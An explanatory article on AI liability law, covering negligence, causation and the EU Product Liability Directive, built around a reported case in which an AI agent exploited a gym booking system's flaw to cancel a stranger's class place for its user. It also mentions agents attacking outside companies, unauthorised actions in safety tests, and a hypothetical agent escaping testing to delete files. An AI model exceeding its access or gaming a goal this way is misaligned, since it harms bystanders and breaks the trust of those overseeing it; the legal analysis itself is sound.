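# AI liability rules and the evidence for defect, misuse or autonomous choice

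## Who pays when an AI system causes harm, and why the cause matters

AI liability rules decide who must compensate a person when an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes harm. Most of these rules are older than AI. They come mainly from tort law, the part of private law that lets an injured person claim money from someone who wronged them, even if the two never had a contract. Software is not a legal person, so a court can only order a person or company behind the system to pay. The usual candidates are the developer, which trains or builds the AI model or system; the deployer, which puts the system to work or offers it to others under its own control; and the user, who gives it instructions. The person seeking compensation, called the claimant, often never used the system.

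Who pays often depends on what caused the harm. The developer tends to pay if the product was flawed, and the user or deployer if it was misused. AI agents are systems that pursue a goal over several steps by using tools such as a browser, code or email. They have added a third possible cause, an autonomous choice, meaning a harmful step that the system selected itself and no person instructed or specifically foresaw. The term does not imply consciousness. An attribution is a finding about which cause, and so which party, was behind a harm.

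### The fitness-class case

A small incident in Australia raises all of these possibilities. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, a man told his AI agent to find him a place in a full fitness class. The agent allegedly broke into the gym's booking software and took away another customer's place. The incident dates from April 2026 but became widely known only when Australia's ABC News reported it on 10 August.

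The user was running OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to a person's accounts and takes instructions through WhatsApp. Tidy (2026), in *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot*, identified the model as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The user had already let the agent manage his email and calendar and book restaurants. When given the gym task, the agent found that it could reserve classes months further ahead than the gym's rules allowed. When the user was fourth on the waiting list for another class, the agent cancelled the place of the person at the top and reported that he had moved up to third.

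The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* explains why the agent could not reverse the removal when its user told it to. The gym's booking software accepted commands through an API, an interface that lets one program operate another. The API refused the agent's attempts to make reservations or join waiting lists for other people's accounts, but it did not check whose account a cancellation affected. The agent could therefore remove the stranger but not put them back. At the user's request, the agent then drafted an email disclosing the flaw to the software provider, and the user approved it. Nobody appears to have told the person who lost the place.

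The public knows all this from the user's own account and his messages with the agent. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* reported that many readers doubted the story because he works for a company that sells AI products. He has since deleted his blog post about it. The press accounts also disagree on the order of events, which matters in law. In Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) and the Information Age article, the user asked to move up the list and the agent then cancelled the stranger's place. According to The Next Web, the agent had already cancelled it before he asked, to test what the booking system would permit.

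### Where a harmful step can arise

Tuquero (2026) explains in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* that a person sets up an agent by giving a large language model access to tools and a set of instructions. The user states a goal, and the agent then works in a loop. The model produces a plan, or just a next step, and expresses it as a tool call, which is a command that the surrounding software carries out. The result comes back to the model as text, the model uses it to produce another step, and the loop runs until the goal is met or something stops it.

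Things can go wrong at any step in this loop. A goal such as "move me up the list" does not specify the means, so the agent's plan may include one the user never imagined. Axios observed that across dozens of recent breaches, humans set the objective and agents improvised how to reach it. A tool call takes effect at once if the user has allowed the agent to act without asking, whereas an approval step would have shown the user the cancellation first. The outside system may also accept a command it should refuse. In the gym case, the agent learned from the accepted command that cancelling other people worked, and this informed its next step.

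Maarten Sap, a computer scientist whom Tuquero interviewed, suggests that a model may propose such a step because developers train it to follow users' instructions, which can conflict with other expectations, such as not hacking into systems. The Australian Signals Directorate, or ASD (2026), the government's cyber-security agency, classed the gym incident as specification gaming, in which an agent meets the literal objective in a way that conflicts with what the user wanted.

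### Three explanations of one cancellation

Someone who blames unsafe design would argue that the product was defective because it was less safe than people are entitled to expect, or than a reasonable alternative design would have been. Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of IT, told Information Age that OpenClaw gives a model tools, browsing and multi-step planning without strong guardrails. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, replied that the same thing could happen with any comparable software and that the latest models from the leading laboratories usually reject such behaviour. That defence of OpenClaw is awkward for the model's developer, because if other models refuse, a safer design was possible. A claimant would still have to say which of two developers supplied the unsafe part, since Anthropic built the model and a separate project built the software that turned it into an agent.

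Others blame the user. The security researcher Florian Roth, quoted by The Next Web, argued that the man had asked for first place on the list when no legitimate feature could give it to him. ASD's advice implies a related criticism about permissions. It recommends that individuals keep agents to low-risk tasks, avoid granting broad access, and have a human approve what agents do, especially where third parties may be affected. On this view the cause was misuse (using or altering a system outside its intended purpose or instructions) or at least careless use, so the user pays, or a deployer would if a company had set up the agent for him. Engadget's Lawrence Bonk disagreed. Companies selling agents typically demonstrate them by booking things, and it would be odd to expect a customer to add that the booking should involve no hacking. Ordinary use of a product for its advertised purpose is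 hard to call misuse, though the request to jump the queue comes closer to it than the request to book.

The remaining explanation is that the agent chose this action itself. The user says he never intended to cancel anyone's place, and no report suggests that anyone at Anthropic or OpenClaw intended it either. In that case, it is unclear who pays. Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer who spoke to ABC News, said the possibilities include the user, the designer of the agent software, the developer of the model and even the operator of the vulnerable booking system. He called the question an unknown area of liability in Australia.

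All three explanations can be true of the same cancellation. The model may have lacked a safeguard it should have had, the user may have given it too much access and too loose an instruction, and the agent may still have selected the cancellation without anyone asking for it. Andrew Kay, an engineer at the security company Illumio, told Information Age that the user's goal set off the event, the AI's autonomy made it worse, and the gym's missing check let it through.

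"Autonomous choice" describes how one step in the loop came about, while "defect" and "misuse" are judgments on the product and on the people who handled it beforehand. Evidence that the agent selected the step itself therefore doesn't settle whether a better design or a more careful user would have prevented it. The judgments on design and use can also overlap, because what looks like a user's carelessness may be evidence of a defect. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper on tracing culpability in AI systems, considers agents that hand work to further agents out of the user's sight. It argues that if the developer's architecture stops the user from seeing what happens, the user's failure to intervene is a foreseeable result of that design.

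### What the claimant would have to prove

Losing a place in a queue for an exercise class is too small a loss to take to court. But suppose the queue had been for a medical scan, and the person at the top became seriously ill because of the delay. She would have no contract with the user, OpenClaw or Anthropic, so her claim would be in tort.

Her most likely claim is in negligence, which is liability for failing to take reasonable care. She must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard that duty required, and so caused her foreseeable harm. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, explains these concepts. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts under the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published it in July 2026. The statement binds no court and does not cover Australia,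 though Australian negligence law has the same common-law roots. A claim against the user would concern what he asked the AI system to do and what access he gave it. A claim against the developer would concern testing, release, monitoring and safeguards, which the American law professor Ryan Calo listed for Axios. Calo thinks courts are unlikely, under current US law, to go further and hold AI makers strictly liable, at least if they regard AI as socially useful.

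Strict liability is liability without proof of carelessness. In product law, the claimant must still show that the product was defective. The woman who lost her scan would need to prove that the model, or the software around it, was less safe than it should have been, but not that Anthropic tested its model badly. Some proposals for strict liability would also remove the need to prove a defect.

On either route she must connect the defendant to the harm, starting with the but-for test. A but-for cause is a factor without which the harm would not have happened. The gym case has at least four. The stranger would have kept the place if the user had not set the agent to work on the gym's system, if the software had required approval for each cancellation, if the model had declined to act on other people's bookings, or if the API had checked who was cancelling. The test excludes irrelevant factors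 but does not choose among the relevant ones. It also shows why the order of events matters. If the cancellation came before the request to move up the list, as The Next Web reports, that request did not cause the harm, and Roth's criticism of the user is much weaker. The user's earlier decision to let the agent act freely would still count as a cause.

To apply the test, a court has to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. That is easy for the API, because a working check returns a refusal, but hard for the model. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the Taskforce acknowledges that a system may be too opaque for anyone to establish what would have happened otherwise, but does not regard this difficulty as unique to AI. Courts can relax the test in limited circumstances. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains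 that English law may accept proof that a party "materially contributed to the damage" where several parties each breached a duty and contributed to a single harm, but no one contribution was necessary or sufficient for it. This might apply if a clinic's booking server collapsed under commands from many companies' badly configured agents, none of which could have brought it down alone. The gym case would not need this exception, because each of its separate causes was necessary.

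Foreseeability further limits who is liable, because a negligent person generally answers only for the kind of harm that a reasonable person in their position would have anticipated. Whether harm caused by an agent was foreseeable depends largely on how broadly the harm is described. Hardly anyone could have predicted that an agent would use a particular missing check to cancel the first person on a particular list, but it is much easier to predict that an agent with access to outside systems might exploit some flaw to reach its goal. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* notes the same problem in the Taskforce's draft, where a court may have to ask whether a reasonable programmer could have predicted the manner of failure, since AI can reach an objective in unexpected ways. The final statement favours the broader description. Under it, a developer or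 deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for autonomous acts "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable", as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*.

Dates also matter, because a court considers what the defendant could have foreseen at the time of the conduct. The gym incident happened in April 2026, before OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that summer that their own agents had attacked outside companies. By August, The Next Web was citing tests in which Britain's AI Security Institute logged 19 unauthorised actions across 122 runs. A developer who released a similar agent after that would find it hard to argue that such an act was unforeseeable.

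*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026), another legal paper, describes the case in which these tests leave nobody but the claimant to pay. According to the paper, tort law on AI depends on how far the user controlled the output and how far the developer could foresee the uses and harms. If the user had no real control and the developer no foresight, neither is clearly responsible, and the philosopher Andreas Matthias calls the result a "responsibility gap". Where nobody is at fault and strict liability does not apply, the claimant bears the loss.

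She also carries the burden of proof, so she loses if the evidence is too thin to decide the point. The standard of proof in a civil case is the balance of probabilities, which means more likely than not. She has proved causation on that point if a court thinks it 60 per cent likely that an approval step would have saved her place, but not if it thinks it 45 per cent likely. Defect, misuse and autonomous choice can overlap, so a court may find more than one of them proved, and it can divide responsibility among several defendants. If they excluded one another and the evidence left them at 40, 35 and 25 per cent, none would pass the threshold, and she would fail against everyone.

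A claimant does not always need to know what went on inside the system. Anat Lior, a law professor, gave Axios the example of an autonomous vehicle that runs a red light, where a court may reasonably infer fault from the event alone. The inference is weaker for an AI agent. A cancelled gym booking shows that something went wrong, but the gym, the user and two developers could each say the fault lay elsewhere.

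### Tracing a harm to a design choice

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, treats this as a general problem, stating that harms from AI are "difficult to trace to specific design choices" (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). Much information about how companies manage risk is not public, and responsibility is spread over developers, the firms that build applications on their models, deployers and users. Agents that act with less human oversight add to the uncertainty. The report describes these obstacles to assigning liability but does not recommend any policy.

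The obstacle is greatest for the claimant. The person whom the agent removed from the gym's list lacks the WhatsApp messages, the commands that the agent sent, and access to Anthropic's tests of its model. The cause will be even harder to prove in larger systems. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) interviews Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who describes an agent that distributes one task across thousands of other agents, after which no human can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions. Even in the gym case, with one user, one agent and surviving messages, the published accounts differ on whether the request or the cancellation came first.

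## How the EU Product Liability Directive decides that an AI product was defective

A claimant who has neither the agent's messages nor the developer's tests is better off under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive than in negligence. The directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces one from 1985. It makes the manufacturer strictly liable, so the claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between the two, but does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can sometimes presume the defect or the causal link.

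An EU directive takes effect through national law, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt theirs. The new rules apply to products that first reach the EU market, or first enter commercial use there, on or after that date. Most of the directive's text on unpredictable or opaque AI systems is in its 64 recitals, which come before the articles and give the reasons for them. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot create liability by itself.

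A hypothetical consumer in Germany subscribes to an AI agent in February 2027, a month after it first went on sale in the EU. The company selling it, the agent developer, built it on a language model from another company, the model developer. She asks the agent to free up space on her home computer and goes out. While she is out, it deletes a folder of family photographs and several e-books. She has no backup, and a data-recovery firm charges her €900 to retrieve most of the photographs.

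She might call the deletion the agent's autonomous choice, because she never mentioned the photographs and neither company intended to delete them. The developers might call it misuse, because she gave a loose instruction and left the agent unsupervised. The directive's articles use neither term, but both ideas are relevant to other tests, mainly those for defect and for the claimant's own fault.

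### Software as a product

Article 4 defines a product as any movable item and expressly includes software. Januschewsky notes in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) that whether software counted as a product was disputed under the old rules. Under recital 13, software is a product whether it sits on a device or runs in the cloud, and providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. A court can therefore treat an AI agent as a product without knowing why it acted.

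However, the court may need to know how the deletion came about, because recital 13 excludes information from the definition of a product. The Berlin law professor Gerhard Wagner applied this exclusion to chatbots in his written evidence to the German parliament, *Schriftliche Stellungnahme des Sachverständigen Prof. Dr. Gerhard Wagner* (2026). The EU's Court of Justice had held in *Krone* that information fell outside the old directive, and Wagner concludes that a chatbot's grossly wrong medical advice falls outside the new one too, even if the advice damages someone's health.

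If the agent ran the deletion command, the operation of the software destroyed the files and the directive applies. If a chatbot only suggested the command and the woman typed it in, the developer could argue that she acted on information. This distinction may be hard to maintain, since a chatbot's answer is also the output of running software.

The claimant does not have to work out which of the two developers supplied the unsafe part. Under Article 8, the agent developer is liable for the whole product, including a defective model that it built into the agent. The model developer is also liable if its model made the agent defective. If both are liable, Article 12 allows the claimant to recover the full sum from either. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can also claim against its importer or its authorised representative in the EU.

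Which company's part failed matters again when the companies divide the compensation between them. The German government's bill to implement the directive, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Bundesregierung, 2026), makes each company's share depend largely on how far it caused the damage. The model developer also escapes liability to the claimant if it proves that the defect came from the agent's design or from the agent developer's instructions.

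Article 2 exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for it. If the woman had connected a volunteer's free agent to a commercial model herself, she would probably have a claim only against the model developer. She would have to show that the model was defective, so the court would need to determine which part failed.

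Article 4 also extends a manufacturer's responsibility beyond the sale. A product stays within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. A model that runs on its developer's servers would normally meet this condition throughout its commercial life.

### Which losses count

Article 6 of the directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data. Files such as photographs and e-books qualify only if their owner did not use them for work at all, whereas a laptop used for both work and private life is still covered.

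She can claim the €900, because recital 20 includes the cost of recovering data. She would have no claim if she could have restored everything from a backup at no cost. Januschewsky points out that claimants no longer bear the first €500 of property damage, which makes small claims more practical. But Wagner expects that claims over private data will usually be worth little. Under the German bill, she could claim the price of replacing an e-book, whether or not she buys it again, but nothing for the sentimental value of photographs that the firm could not recover. The directive would have allowed Germany to compensate such non-financial loss.

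Suppose the agent had left her files alone and bought her a non-refundable flight she did not want. The price of the flight would be pure economic loss, meaning a financial loss that does not result from injury or from damage to property or data. Under recital 24, pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not by themselves give rise to liability. The lost place in the gym class would be excluded for the same reason as the flight. A financial loss that follows from the deletion does count, such as the fee for replacing a scanned certificate. For excluded losses, she would have to rely on contract or national tort law. The EU had planned to adapt national tort law through a separate AI Liability Directive, but the proposal has since been withdrawn.

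The court needs to know which files disappeared, what she used them for and what it cost to restore them, and none of these facts depends on why the agent acted.

### The safety people are entitled to expect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that EU or national law requires. The standard is objective because, according to recital 30, it depends on what the public at large may expect, not on what a particular customer hoped for. It concerns safety rather than usefulness, so an agent that failed to free any disk space would be a poor product but not a defective one. Because Article 6 protects private data, an agent's safety presumably includes not destroying such data.

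Article 7 requires the court to consider all the circumstances, including the product's design and instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use, the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it, cybersecurity requirements, and any ability to keep learning after release.

Courts assess whether a product was defective in light of its foreseeable use, which under recital 31 includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator losing concentration or children behaving as children do. Suppose the woman had told the agent to empty a folder, forgetting that her photographs were in it. The agent would have done what she asked, but she could argue that people often forget what a folder contains and that a safe agent would list the photographs and ask first. Her argument would be much weaker if she had switched off a confirmation step and then dismissed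 a warning that named the folder. A general warning in the terms of use would not protect the developer, because under recital 31 a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

The directive covers autonomous choice under a product's ability to keep learning. Under recital 32, people may legitimately expect developers to design software and its algorithms to prevent hazardous behaviour, so a manufacturer whose design gives a product "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm. It therefore does not help the developer to prove that the agent chose the deletion itself and that nobody foresaw it.

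The scope of this recital is less certain. It concerns products that learn or acquire new features after release, and many language models stay fixed between updates, so a developer could argue that a fixed model does not "develop" anything. But the expectation of preventing hazardous behaviour probably applies to software generally, and an agent that stores memories of its user probably counts as changing after release. Even if the recital applies, a court would still have to find a defect, meaning that the deletion fell short of the safety the public is entitled to expect.

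To decide whether an AI agent was defective, a court needs evidence of the instruction, the agent's actions and the safeguards around them. It does not need to know whether the model misunderstood the word "space" in the instruction, took its goal too literally or reproduced a pattern from its training data. The cause matters if something outside the product might have caused the damage, such as a failing disk or a separate program that was clearing old files at the same time.

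Deciding how safe an AI agent must be is hard because the directive sets no acceptable failure rate. If a factory turns out one cracked bottle in a million, that bottle is less safe than the rest and is defective. But every copy of an agent is identical, so a harmful deletion that happens once in a million tasks reflects a small risk in every copy. Nicolas notes in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) that courts will have to settle when a software error justifies compensation. Under Article 7, a product is not defective merely because a better one is on the market. Proof that a rival's agent would have asked before deleting may help to show what people can expect, but it is not enough alone.

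### When someone changes the product

The company that first sold a product may not have created the risk that caused the harm. Under Article 8, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into commercial use, therefore counts as its manufacturer. Where product safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial under Article 4 if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its original risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of an existing one or raises the risk.

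A business that retrained the model to work without asking for approval and then sold it could meet this test. The woman would not become a manufacturer by altering the agent on her own computer, because she does not supply it to anyone or use it commercially. Her alteration might still count as fault.

Under recital 40, an AI system's continuous learning may also count as a substantial modification, and the law then treats the changed product as newly released at the time of the change. If the change happens within the original developer's control, that developer remains liable. This reasoning suggests that an agent first sold in 2025 could come under the new rules after a large enough update in 2027, although courts will have to confirm it.

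The defence for a business that modified the product is one of the few points where the inner cause may decide a case. The business avoids liability if it proves that the defect relates to a part its modification did not affect. That is easy to prove if the business replaced a machine's motor and the defect is in the old brakes. Retraining a language model can change its behaviour on tasks very different from the one the business had in mind, so proving that the deletion had nothing to do with the retraining might require an explanation of the model that nobody can give. The business bears the burden of proof, so the lack of an explanation would not defeat the claim.

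### Getting at the developer's evidence

The woman can see that her files are gone, and her computer may hold some record of what the agent did. The developers have the other evidence, such as the full record of the agent's commands, tests of how it handles deletion, and complaints from other customers. Under Article 9, once she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. She can do this by showing her instruction, the missing folder and the time of the deletion, without explaining why the agent acted.

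The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate and must protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who may attend a hearing. It can also require the developer to present technical material in an understandable form. Under Recital 42, disclosure includes documents that the defendant has to create by compiling or sorting evidence it already has, such as a summary of every similar complaint. It probably doesn't include a new experiment, such as running the same task a thousand times to see how often the photographs disappear.

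The duty also applies to the woman. If the developers show that they need evidence for their defence, they can obtain her messages to the agent and her permission settings.

Wagner identifies several gaps in the German version. Claimants can obtain disclosure only after they sue, although he expects developers to hand over useful evidence earlier to deter hopeless claims. The rule does not require disclosure from third parties, including the safety authorities to which manufacturers report problems. If the woman sued only the agent developer, she could not use the rule to obtain the model developer's test results, which is a practical reason to sue both. A claimant who sues in ordinary tort, perhaps because she lost business files, apparently cannot use the rule at all, a distinction Wagner considers absurd.

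He also wanted a procedure in which only the judge and neutral experts see the most sensitive material. The government relied on existing trade secret law instead. In its bill, it estimated that disclosure would cost businesses about €26,000 a year and the state courts about €35,000, which suggests that it expected few disclosure orders.

### Proving a defect nobody can explain

Article 10 leaves the burden of proof with the claimant but provides five rebuttable presumptions, which are facts the court treats as proved unless the other side disproves them.

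| Provision | What has to be established | What the court presumes |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10(2)(a) | The defendant failed to disclose evidence as required | Defect |
| Article 10(2)(b) | The product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect |
| Article 10(2)(c) | An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use, or in ordinary circumstances, caused the damage | Defect |
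| Article 10(3) | The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link |
| Article 10(4) | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

None of these presumptions requires the claimant to explain the agent's behaviour. Recital 46 gives a glass bottle that explodes in normal use as an example of an obvious malfunction. An agent that wiped an entire computer when its user asked for a weather forecast would come close to that. The deleted photographs are a less clear case, because deleting files does free up space and the developers can argue that the agent carried out a vague instruction. The recital reserves this presumption for cases where nobody disputes that the product was defective, so the woman should not depend on it.

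The presumption of a causal link helps the claimant once she has established a defect. If the agent lacked a confirmation step it should have had, losing wanted files is the kind of damage one would expect. Under Recital 47, this judgment rests mainly on similar cases, so records of other incidents could help her more than an analysis of the model.

Article 10(4) is the provision most relevant to AI. In recital 48, the European Parliament and Council give machine learning as one reason a case may be too complex for ordinary proof. Another is a causal link that the claimant could prove only by explaining "the inner workings of an AI system". The claimant has to argue that proof is excessively difficult, but she doesn't have to prove this or identify the features that make the system hard to explain. She must still show that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused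 the damage, depending on which she cannot prove.

The directive does not define "likely". According to recital 48, national courts often require a high degree of probability, and Article 10(4) is meant to set a lower standard. If the evidence makes it 65 per cent likely that the agent lacked a safeguard the public could expect, that would not satisfy a court that normally requires near certainty, but it could be enough under Article 10(4). The benefit is less clear in a country where the ordinary standard is already "more likely than not".

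Article 10 does not presume the damage either, so she has to prove that the photographs existed and that she lost them. If the disk might have failed on its own, she also needs some evidence pointing to the agent before a court could regard a defect as the likely cause.

### What the developer can say in reply

The developers may rebut any of these presumptions. They can dispute that proof was excessively difficult or that a defect was likely. They can also dispute the facts, for instance with a log showing that the agent listed the photographs and the woman approved their deletion, or that a synchronisation program removed them first. Finally, they can argue that the agent was as safe as people are entitled to expect, using tests which show that it reliably asks before deleting personal files.

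Developers who can explain the model's internal processing could also use that explanation to help rebut the presumption. Without one, they need other evidence, or the presumption stands. The directive therefore shifts much of the risk that a system cannot be explained from the claimant to the developer. How much depends on national courts, because Article 10 does not specify how strong the rebuttal must be. If a court accepted good average test results as sufficient, much of that risk would return to the claimant, because good averages do not rule out rare failures.

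One problem with the presumption for breaches of safety rules is that, according to Wagner, it contradicts another article of the directive. Under Article 7, a product without the safety that the law requires is always defective, but under Article 10, a breach of mandatory safety requirements only creates a presumption of defect, which the developer may rebut. Germany copied both rules into its bill, and Wagner expects that the Court of Justice will have to resolve the conflict.

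The other problem is that a claimant cannot obtain the presumption by showing breach of a duty that does not yet apply. The EU's AI Act is the most obvious source of safety duties for AI, but the EU has postponed some of them through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-Verordnung* (2026). If a duty to build in logging is among those postponed, a claimant cannot rely on its breach until it takes effect, even though recital 46 gives such a duty as an example of a rule whose breach should count.

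The delay may make little difference to the woman with the deleted photographs. Many of the AI Act's safety duties apply only to high-risk systems, and a home agent that tidies files may not be one. A breached safety rule would also help her only if it was meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered, so a rule against physical injury would not. The delay matters more to someone injured by an AI system in a setting that the Act regards as high-risk, though that person can still use the other presumptions.

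### Defences and the limits of scientific knowledge

After a claimant has established a defect and a causal link, a developer can still avoid liability by proving one of the exemptions in Article 11. A traditional manufacturer could argue that the defect probably arose after the product left the factory. This defence is largely unavailable to developers of AI agents, because Article 11 excludes it where the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. It can still apply if the developer supplied a safety update and the owner did not install it.

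Another exemption, known as the development risk defence, protects a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so it does not matter what the developer itself knew. If the product stays within the developer's control after release, knowledge that becomes accessible during that period also counts. If the agent launched in January 2027, researchers published a way to find the problem that summer, and the agent deleted the files in autumn, a developer still in control of it could not rely on what was known at launch.

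The defence seems to suit AI because developers often cannot predict what a model will do, but its success depends largely on how the court describes the defect. If the defect is the agent's ability to delete personal files without asking, a simple test would reveal it. If it is an internal tendency to treat old photographs as rubbish under rare conditions, existing methods might not detect it. Article 11 refers to whether the defect could be discovered, which favours the developer less than a rule about whether the particular act could be predicted.

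The presumptions make the defence even harder to prove. Under Article 10(4), a court may accept that an agent was defective even if nobody has identified the defect. The developer would then have to prove that this unidentified defect could not have been discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. In practice, the developer would need to find the cause itself, so an explanation of why the system acted is useful mainly to the defendant at this stage.

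### The claimant's own fault and other people's

The woman's conduct matters again under Article 13, which allows a court to reduce or refuse compensation if her own fault contributed to the damage. Recital 55 gives the example of someone who negligently fails to install an update that would have prevented the harm. A court might find her at fault for keeping no backup or for giving the agent more access than its instructions advised. If it put her share of the responsibility at 30 per cent, she would receive €630 of her €900.

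The user's foreseeable carelessness may help her show that the agent was defective, because a safe design would have allowed for it, but it may also reduce her award. The court has to know what she did and whether it contributed to the deletion, but not how the model processed her words.

The result changes if the photographs belonged to her husband and he brings the claim. Under Article 13, a third party's act or omission does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, so her loose instruction would normally not reduce his compensation. The German bill makes an exception for damage to objects, where the fault of the person in control of the object counts as the owner's, but the exception's wording does not cover data. The Article 13 rule would also protect the woman who lost her medical scan in the earlier example, since any carelessness by the agent's user would be a matter between the developer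 and that user.

An AI agent's autonomous choice is part of the product's behaviour, so a developer cannot treat the agent as a third party whose act caused the harm. Recital 55 refers to the acts of another person, such as a hacker who exploits a weakness in the product, and software is not a person.

### Harm during testing

The directive protects people much less before a product is released. Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased agent, and it escapes its test environment and deletes files on a stranger's home computer. The directive allows compensation for this kind of loss, and the stranger can hardly be at fault. But the directive applies only to products placed on the EU market or put into service, and Article 11 exempts a manufacturer that proves it did neither.

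The stranger's best argument would be that the agent had been "put into service", which Article 4 defines as the first use of a product in the EU, in the course of a commercial activity, when the product was not already on the market. Recital 26 gives the examples of lifts, machinery and medical devices, which may be used without first being sold. The definition would fit fairly well if the developer's staff in Paris already relied on the agent for their daily work, since Article 4 counts a company that develops a product for its own use as a manufacturer. It would fit badly if engineers were only testing whether the agent was safe. Tests in California would fall outside it because the first use was not in the EU.

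Here, even a complete explanation of the agent's action that showed a glaring design flaw would not bring the case within the directive. The stranger would have to sue under national tort law, usually by proving negligence.

### Germany has a new law and Austria does not

Germany has transposed the directive through a new Product Liability Act. According to Januschewsky, the federal parliament (Bundestag) passed the act on 8 October 2026, and official publication followed on 27 October. The act takes effect on 9 December. Products marketed before that date stay under the German act of 1989.

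By 4 December, the Austrian government had not introduced a bill to implement the directive. The justice ministry had sent a draft to parliament on 23 October, and the public consultation had closed on 12 November. The draft would apply to products marketed or put into service after 8 December 2026. Januschewsky advises software companies to prepare as if the new law already applied, because the directive leaves Austria little freedom over its content. The delay could still matter to a claimant, because a directive does not by itself impose obligations on private companies. Until parliament passes the law, she would have to rely on existing Austrian law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as the wording of the Austrian law permits.

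The development risk defence is one of the few points on which member states have a choice. Under Article 18, a country that already excludes the defence may keep excluding it if it notifies the European Commission by 9 December 2026. A country that has allowed the defence may remove it only for specific categories of product, and only if this is proportionate and serves the public interest.

The German bill kept the defence and its existing exception for genetically modified products, but did not add an exception for AI. Wagner supported this. He knows of no case in 40 years in which a German manufacturer used the defence successfully, partly because the courts do not allow it for manufacturing faults in individual items. He also argues that the defence is rarely needed, because a technology that did not exist when a product was released cannot make that product defective. That argument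 is weaker for AI agents, because their developers keep control of them after release and a court may therefore judge their safety as of a later date.

Austria's current act, from 1988, also allows the defence. To deny it to AI developers in its new law, Austria would therefore have to treat AI as a specific category and justify that choice to the Commission.

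## Negligence, misuse and the split between developer and deployer

People whose losses fall outside the EU directive, such as the stranger whose files an unreleased agent deleted, usually have to prove negligence, as do most claimants in the United States who cannot show that a product was defective. State courts make most American tort law, and no federal statute specifies who pays for harm caused by AI.

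A claimant in negligence must prove a duty of care, a breach of that duty, harm, and a causal link between the breach and the harm. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) applies these elements to AI and concludes that tort law needs some adjustments but does not need to be replaced.

Suppose the earlier example of the cancelled medical scan took place in an American state. A man asks a scheduling agent to get him an earlier scan, and the agent cancels the appointment of the woman at the top of the list. Her diagnosis comes two months late and she becomes seriously ill. A scheduling company, the deployer, sold the man the agent. The agent runs on a model from another company, the developer.

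### Duty and breach

Developers generally have a duty to build reliable software and to tell customers how to use it reliably. According to Herbosch, a deployer's duty depends on its relationship with the person harmed, so a doctor who relies on an AI system owes patients the same care as any other doctor. Using AI does not by itself create a special duty. Anyone whose conduct puts other people at risk of physical harm also has a general duty to take reasonable care. The scheduling company handles medical appointments, so it probably owes the woman a duty even though she is not its customer. Her claim would be weaker if she had lost only money, because negligence law sometimes limits recovery for purely economic loss and American product liability law excludes it.

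Breach is harder to prove, because every AI system makes mistakes and a mistake alone does not show carelessness. American courts often ask whether a further precaution was worth its cost. Judge Learned Hand expressed this test as a formula in a 1947 case about a barge. A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution for which

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss.

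Suppose the agent wrongly cancels two medical appointments a year, at an average cost to the patient of $100,000 each, for an expected loss of $200,000 a year. If an approval step costs $50,000 a year and prevents 80 per cent of that loss, it saves patients $160,000 a year, and leaving it out is careless. The formula would not require another $10 million of testing to prevent the remaining $40,000 of annual loss. A court can make this calculation from failure rates, typical losses and the price of safeguards, without knowing why the model proposed the cancellation.

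The parties may still disagree about the numbers. Herbosch points out that no single measure captures how well an AI system performs. A tool that reads medical scans does more damage by missing a tumour than by flagging a healthy patient, but too many false alarms make it unusable. Approval steps involve a similar trade-off, since people who dismiss warnings all day become less vigilant, which Herbosch calls alert fatigue. Human workers are a common benchmark, but few employers record how often their staff make the same mistakes.

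The main issues for the deployer are whether it chose a suitable agent and supervised it properly. If nobody can check the agent's individual actions, a court will look harder at the deployer's decisions to use the agent and to keep using it. The scheduling company would be in a much worse position if another patient had already complained about a cancelled appointment.

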